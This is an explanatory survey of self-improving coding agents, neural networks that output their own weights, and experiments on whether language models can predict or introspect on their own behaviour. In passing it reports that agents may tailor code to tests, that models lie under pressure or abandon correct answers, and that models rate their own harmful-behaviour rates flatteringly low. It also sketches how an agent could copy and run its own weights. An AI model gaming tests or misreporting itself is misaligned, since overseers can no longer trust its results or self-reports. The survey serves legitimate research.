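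The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single coding agent that uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. Its agents produce modified versions of their own code. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system keeps new agents in an archive that grows into a tree, and explores several branches in parallel. A version that looks mediocre can therefore still lead to a good one. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), one agent edits its entire Python codebase, including the code that does the editing.

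Later systems differ mainly in how they choose which agent to modify and what evidence they use. An agent with a high score may have poor descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates each agent by the results of all its descendants. Under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this rating would provably be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but in practice it has to be estimated from tests. Earlier systems usually base an edit on one failed attempt at one task, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Their system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another branch.

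*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the following results. All the tasks come from SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix real problems in software projects.

| system | tasks | result |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | a subset, tested in stages | from 20% to 50% |
| SICA | a random subset | from 17% to 53% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 60 tasks | 56.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | the same 60 tasks | 78.3% |

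The rows don't show which method is best, because the systems used different language models. The last system used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Luck can also inflate the result when a system tests many versions and reports the best. If 50 versions of an agent each have an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, they will solve 30 on average, but the best will typically solve about 39, or 65%, without being any better than the others. A rise from 20% to 50% on that many tasks is too large to come from luck alone, but researchers can measure the true gain only by testing the winner again on new tasks. The AIDE² system keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for an agent to tailor its code to the test.

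Zhang and colleagues observe that even the most advanced of these systems depend on human-written tests. Language models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback, and revising an answer repeatedly usually stops helping after a few rounds.

These agents have exact self-reference for the scaffold because they read its code from a file or from memory, not through the recursion theorem. But the language model that proposes the edits stays the same. In the DGM, every descendant of the first agent can have a different scaffold, but it still uses the original model's weights.

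### How large the weights are

A model could read all its weights at once only if they fit in its context, the text it can process at one time. A model with a trillion weights might have a context of a million tokens. If there are 131,072 possible tokens, each token can encode 17 bits, so a full context holds 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. The figures in the table are for the most compact encoding possible.

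| bits per weight | size of the weights | full contexts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 940,000 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 470,000 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 240,000 |

Even at 4 bits per weight, the model could read only about 1/240,000 of its weights at a time. At 16 bits per weight and 10,000 tokens a second, reading all of them once would take three years.

Zhang and colleagues cite this difference in size as one reason why current models lack complete access to themselves. It does make reading the weights token by token impractical. But it doesn't rule out exact self-reference, because a program never needs to have its whole text in view. A Turing machine sees one square of its tape at a time, and Case's robot copies its mechanism onto the board part by part. An agent with its weights in a file could compute their fingerprint with a few lines of Python:

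```python
import hashlib
with open('weights.bin', 'rb') as f:
    print(hashlib.file_digest(f, 'sha256').hexdigest())
```

At 2 GB a second, this takes about 17 minutes for the 16-bit file, and only the 64-character result has to enter the context. The agent could use this result to check whether another file is an exact copy of its weights. It could also load the file on a second computer and run the copy on a prompt. If both systems choose tokens without randomness and do their arithmetic in the same order, the copy's answer exactly predicts the agent's. The prediction takes as much computation as the answer, and it may become wrong if the agent reads it before answering.

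A computer stores each weight as a fixed string of bits. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, and copying a file of weights a thousand times introduces no rounding error. This counts against another argument by Zhang and colleagues, that a model can describe its weights only approximately because they are numbers rather than symbols, and that errors would build up as descriptions are made from descriptions.

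The main obstacles to an agent reading its own weights are access and cost. Companies keep the weights of many leading models on their own servers, and an agent that uses such a model sends it text over a network, as any customer would. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have this access problem, since anyone can download the weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

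An agent with access to its weights file would have its own exact text but not a usable self-model. The weights determine how the model responds to each prompt, but nobody can work out those responses by reading a list of a trillion numbers. When the model runs, the hardware multiplies by the weights without giving the model a copy to read, much as a processor executes a compiled program that has no copy of its own instructions as data.

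### Networks that output their own weights

A neural network can also learn to produce its own weights. It can't output them all at once, because it has more weights than outputs. If its last layer has 100 inputs and 10 outputs, that layer alone has 1,000 weights. The network in Chang and Lipson's *Neural Network Quine* (2018) instead takes the position of one weight as input and outputs that weight's value.

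The input has a place for each of the network's 20,100 weights, with a 1 in the place for the chosen weight and 0 everywhere else. Connecting these places to the first 100 units takes about 2 million more numbers, which the network would also have to output to reproduce itself fully. To avoid this, Chang and Lipson fixed these numbers at random and excluded them from what the network must output. The network therefore outputs values for about 1% of the numbers that determine its behaviour, although a short program could regenerate the rest from a random seed.

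They measured the error by adding up the squared differences between the real weights and the outputs.

| training method | total squared error | typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| ordinary training, 100 rounds | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| training alternated with regeneration | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

Regeneration means replacing every weight with the network's own prediction of it. Repeating this searches for a fixed point, but without other training it quickly reaches a useless one, where all the weights are 0 and the network describes itself perfectly by outputting 0 everywhere. With a round of ordinary training between regenerations, the weights stayed about as large as in a normal network. But regeneration tends to shrink the weights, which reduces the prediction error without reducing it relative to the size of the weights.

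Self-description became harder when the network was also trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network reached 90.4% accuracy on the digits, compared with 96.3% for an identical network trained only on that task. As training went on, it got better at recognising digits and worse at predicting its own weights.

Self-replicating neural networks are only approximate fixed points, whereas a Python quine reproduces every character of its source. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) defines an ε-fixpoint as a network that reproduces each of its weights with an error below ε. Chang and Lipson's typical error of 0.0065 doesn't guarantee an ε-fixpoint for ε = 0.0065, because some weights may have larger errors. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that such networks don't really replicate themselves, because other software has to train them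 and put their outputs into a new network.

Errors do build up over generations here, as Zhang and colleagues feared. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) report in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* that Chang and Lipson's networks could no longer do the second task after several generations of imperfect copying. In 2021, Ettore Randazzo and colleagues trained networks whose offspring stay close to the original even if the parent's weights are slightly off, partly because some of the weights were copied exactly.

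In a system by Pedersen and colleagues, ordinary software makes an exact copy of the parent network, and the parent then generates small random changes to add to the copy and controls their size. The exact self-description therefore comes from the software that copies the weights, and the network contributes proposed edits to it. In one test, networks evolved to balance a pole on a moving cart, and after 600 generations the researchers swapped left and right in the controls. The population recovered within a few generations.

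### Do models know more about themselves than outsiders?

A language model predicts itself perfectly in one narrow sense, because at the standard setting for randomness, the probability it gives to each next token is exactly the probability that it will output that token. Meulemans and colleagues point to this kind of model as a practical counterpart of their embedded agents, because it predicts its actions and its percepts jointly. However, the probabilities go to the software that chooses the next token and don't become part of the text, so the model can't simply look them up when asked about them. Questions about longer outputs are harder still. To find the probability that it will write a favourable film review, the model would have to add up the probabilities of all possible favourable reviews.

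Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can answer questions about its own short outputs, such as what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to complete a given sentence. They trained a model on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. Both models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The table gives their accuracy on kinds of task that weren't in the training data.

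| model to predict | predicted by itself | predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so greater capability in one model can't fully explain the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% as training data increased, so more data didn't close the gap.

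In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that they had already trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This further training included no questions about its new behaviour. The model's predictions still matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old answers only 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had memorised about itself.

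Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself internally, working out the word it would produce and then finding the second letter without printing the word. This would explain why the ability is limited to short outputs. When asked to predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character that they would write, their models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give up an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

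Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached a different conclusion. They asked 21 open models, without further training, which of two similar sentences was better English. They then correlated each model's answers with the probabilities that it and every other model gave the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of a model that differed only in the random numbers used to start its training. None of the correlations in this test was above 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, also found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

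The two results are compatible. Binder and colleagues compared models from different companies, so part of the advantage may come from a model resembling itself more than it resembles an unrelated model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts. He doesn't think it shows that they observe their own processing. The explanation matters less if we only want accurate predictions, but on Song, Mahowald and Hu's account, a very similar model would predict the model as well as it predicts itself.

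*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, models judged their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their outputs are, no better than they judged another model's. This is a weak test of whether a model can access the internal states of its network, though, because the software that chooses tokens applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation. The model can only infer the temperature from the text, as an outsider would.

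### Predictions about behaviour in general

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without training them to predict themselves. In one task, models had to predict the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in the answer they would give. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. Averaged over four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the other models hadn't learned from examples of the behaviour they were predicting, and the comparison didn't control for similarity between models, so it is weaker evidence of special access than Binder and colleagues' experiment.

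Models do worse on more practical questions. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a school mathematics problem with 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Yet both models predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

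Zeng and colleagues score each model's predictions of its own behavior against a simple rule based only on how the model usually behaves. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answer 5% of the time, a rule that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, so the model has to beat 95% to show any skill. Most models showed limited skill, and stronger models weren't consistently better.

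One mistake suggests that models predict their own behavior from what people usually do instead of examining themselves. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming task was to use certain built-in functions. It answered 92%, because programmers usually use one of them to find a maximum, but only one of its five solutions used any of them.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this explanation on a larger scale, with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. They asked each model how often, in various situations, it would do things like lie under pressure, break a rule, or abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and correlated its predictions with its measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and measured rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that the predictions don't help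 at all.

| source of the prediction | information available | average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| the model, about itself | description of the situation | 0.04 |
| the model, about AI agents in general | description of the situation | 0.16 |
| the model, about itself | its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | the same record | 0.28 |
| the model, about itself | the exact test questions | 0.24 |
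| the model, about AI agents in general | the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| other models, about themselves | the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| average behaviour of other models | measurements only | 0.53 |

The models could partly predict how AI systems behave, but could barely predict how their own behaviour differed from that of other systems. The predictions a model made from the exact questions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Asking a model about "you" mainly made its answers more flattering. On tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

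On some tests, little about a model's results was specific to that model. For example, models largely find the same school and university subjects hard. But in tests of whether agents follow rules, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models, and the models still predicted themselves poorly. Three more powerful models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did no better at reporting on themselves than the smaller ones, though the data do not rule out a modest improvement.

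Blandfort and Pawar explain how this fits with Binder and colleagues' results. When a model processes a prompt, it computes the next word, so training can connect that computation to a question about the word. How often the model gives in to users across thousands of conversations follows from its weights, but the model doesn't compute that rate in any single run.

Models also misjudge whether they can complete a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that most of the models tested predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete, but all were overconfident. Several became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. Some lowered their estimates after seeing their own failures, and then made much better decisions about which tasks to attempt.

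### Reports about internal states

Other experiments test whether models can report on their activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examines two kinds of evidence. In the first, researchers sort texts into two groups by a model's activations, and the model learns from examples to predict a text's group. A simple classifier given only the input text did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the texts, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

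The second kind comes from Lindsey, who added a pattern representing some concept to the activations of Claude models and found that the models sometimes noticed. A model could pass this test by detecting that something is unusual, without knowing that anyone has changed its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an intervention in these trials too. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

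Singh and colleagues compare the ability they are looking for to reflection in programming languages. Every language model uses its activations, as every program uses the values in its memory, but so far there is little evidence that any model can also obtain descriptions of its activations and act on those descriptions.

### Training a model to predict itself

Zeng and colleagues improved self-prediction in three families of open-weight models by training them on questions about their own behaviour. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question the models hadn't been trained on. They don't regard this as clear evidence of introspection, because tests across models suggested that the models had learned about behaviour without gaining special access to its causes.

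Such training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Zeng and colleagues mostly used answers measured before training, assuming that behaviour would change little. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The behaviour changed enough that the trained models partly described how they had behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

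Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, just as a public forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model gives in to users 30% of the time, and that training it to predict a rate x changes the real rate to 0.15 + 0.3x. After training to predict 30%, the model gives in 24% of the time. Training it to predict 24% then lowers the rate to 22.2%, and further rounds approach 21.4%, where prediction and behaviour agree. Each round requires new measurements and more training.

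Kleene's construction avoids this problem for a program's text because it builds the program and its description together, so they agree exactly from the start. No comparable construction exists for a language model's self-model, so researchers have to train the model and then measure whether its predictions about itself are still right.

### Comparing current systems with full introspection

Zhang and colleagues say that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". They define full introspection as four abilities, and judge that current systems can model their own computation only partially, are weak at running that model to predict their behaviour, are unreliable at comparing the predictions with what happens, and can modify themselves in response only in shallow ways.

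The tests of self-prediction support the first two ratings. Models encode some general information about AI behaviour and can predict some of their own short outputs, but they don't have anything close to a complete model of their own computation. The last rating depends on what counts as the system, because the coding agents make large and useful changes to their scaffolds but don't change the language models that provide most of the agents' ability.

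Zhang and colleagues' structural reasons are less convincing. They cite the size of the weights, and they argue that a language model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas true introspection requires a system to simulate itself to arbitrary depth. The fixed computation does limit what a model can work out before producing a token, but it doesn't limit an agent that can run programs for as long as it needs, including a copy of its own model. Their formal introspection program doesn't simulate itself to arbitrary depth either, since it stops after T steps.

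The DGM more than doubled its score without access to its weights or a good model of its own behaviour. An agent therefore does not need full introspection to improve its own code, at least for a while and with tests supplied from outside. None of these experiments tests Zhang and colleagues' conjecture, which is about improvement that continues without such help.

An agent may be able to improve its self-model without looking inside itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could keep a written record of its abilities and failures, and Blandfort and Pawar similarly propose letting a system search its own past behaviour. In their experiment, giving a model such a record improved its predictions, although another model made better use of it. Keeping a record doesn't require access to the weights, but an agent that rewrites its scaffold or switches to a new language model would have to measure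 its behaviour again, because the old record describes a different system.
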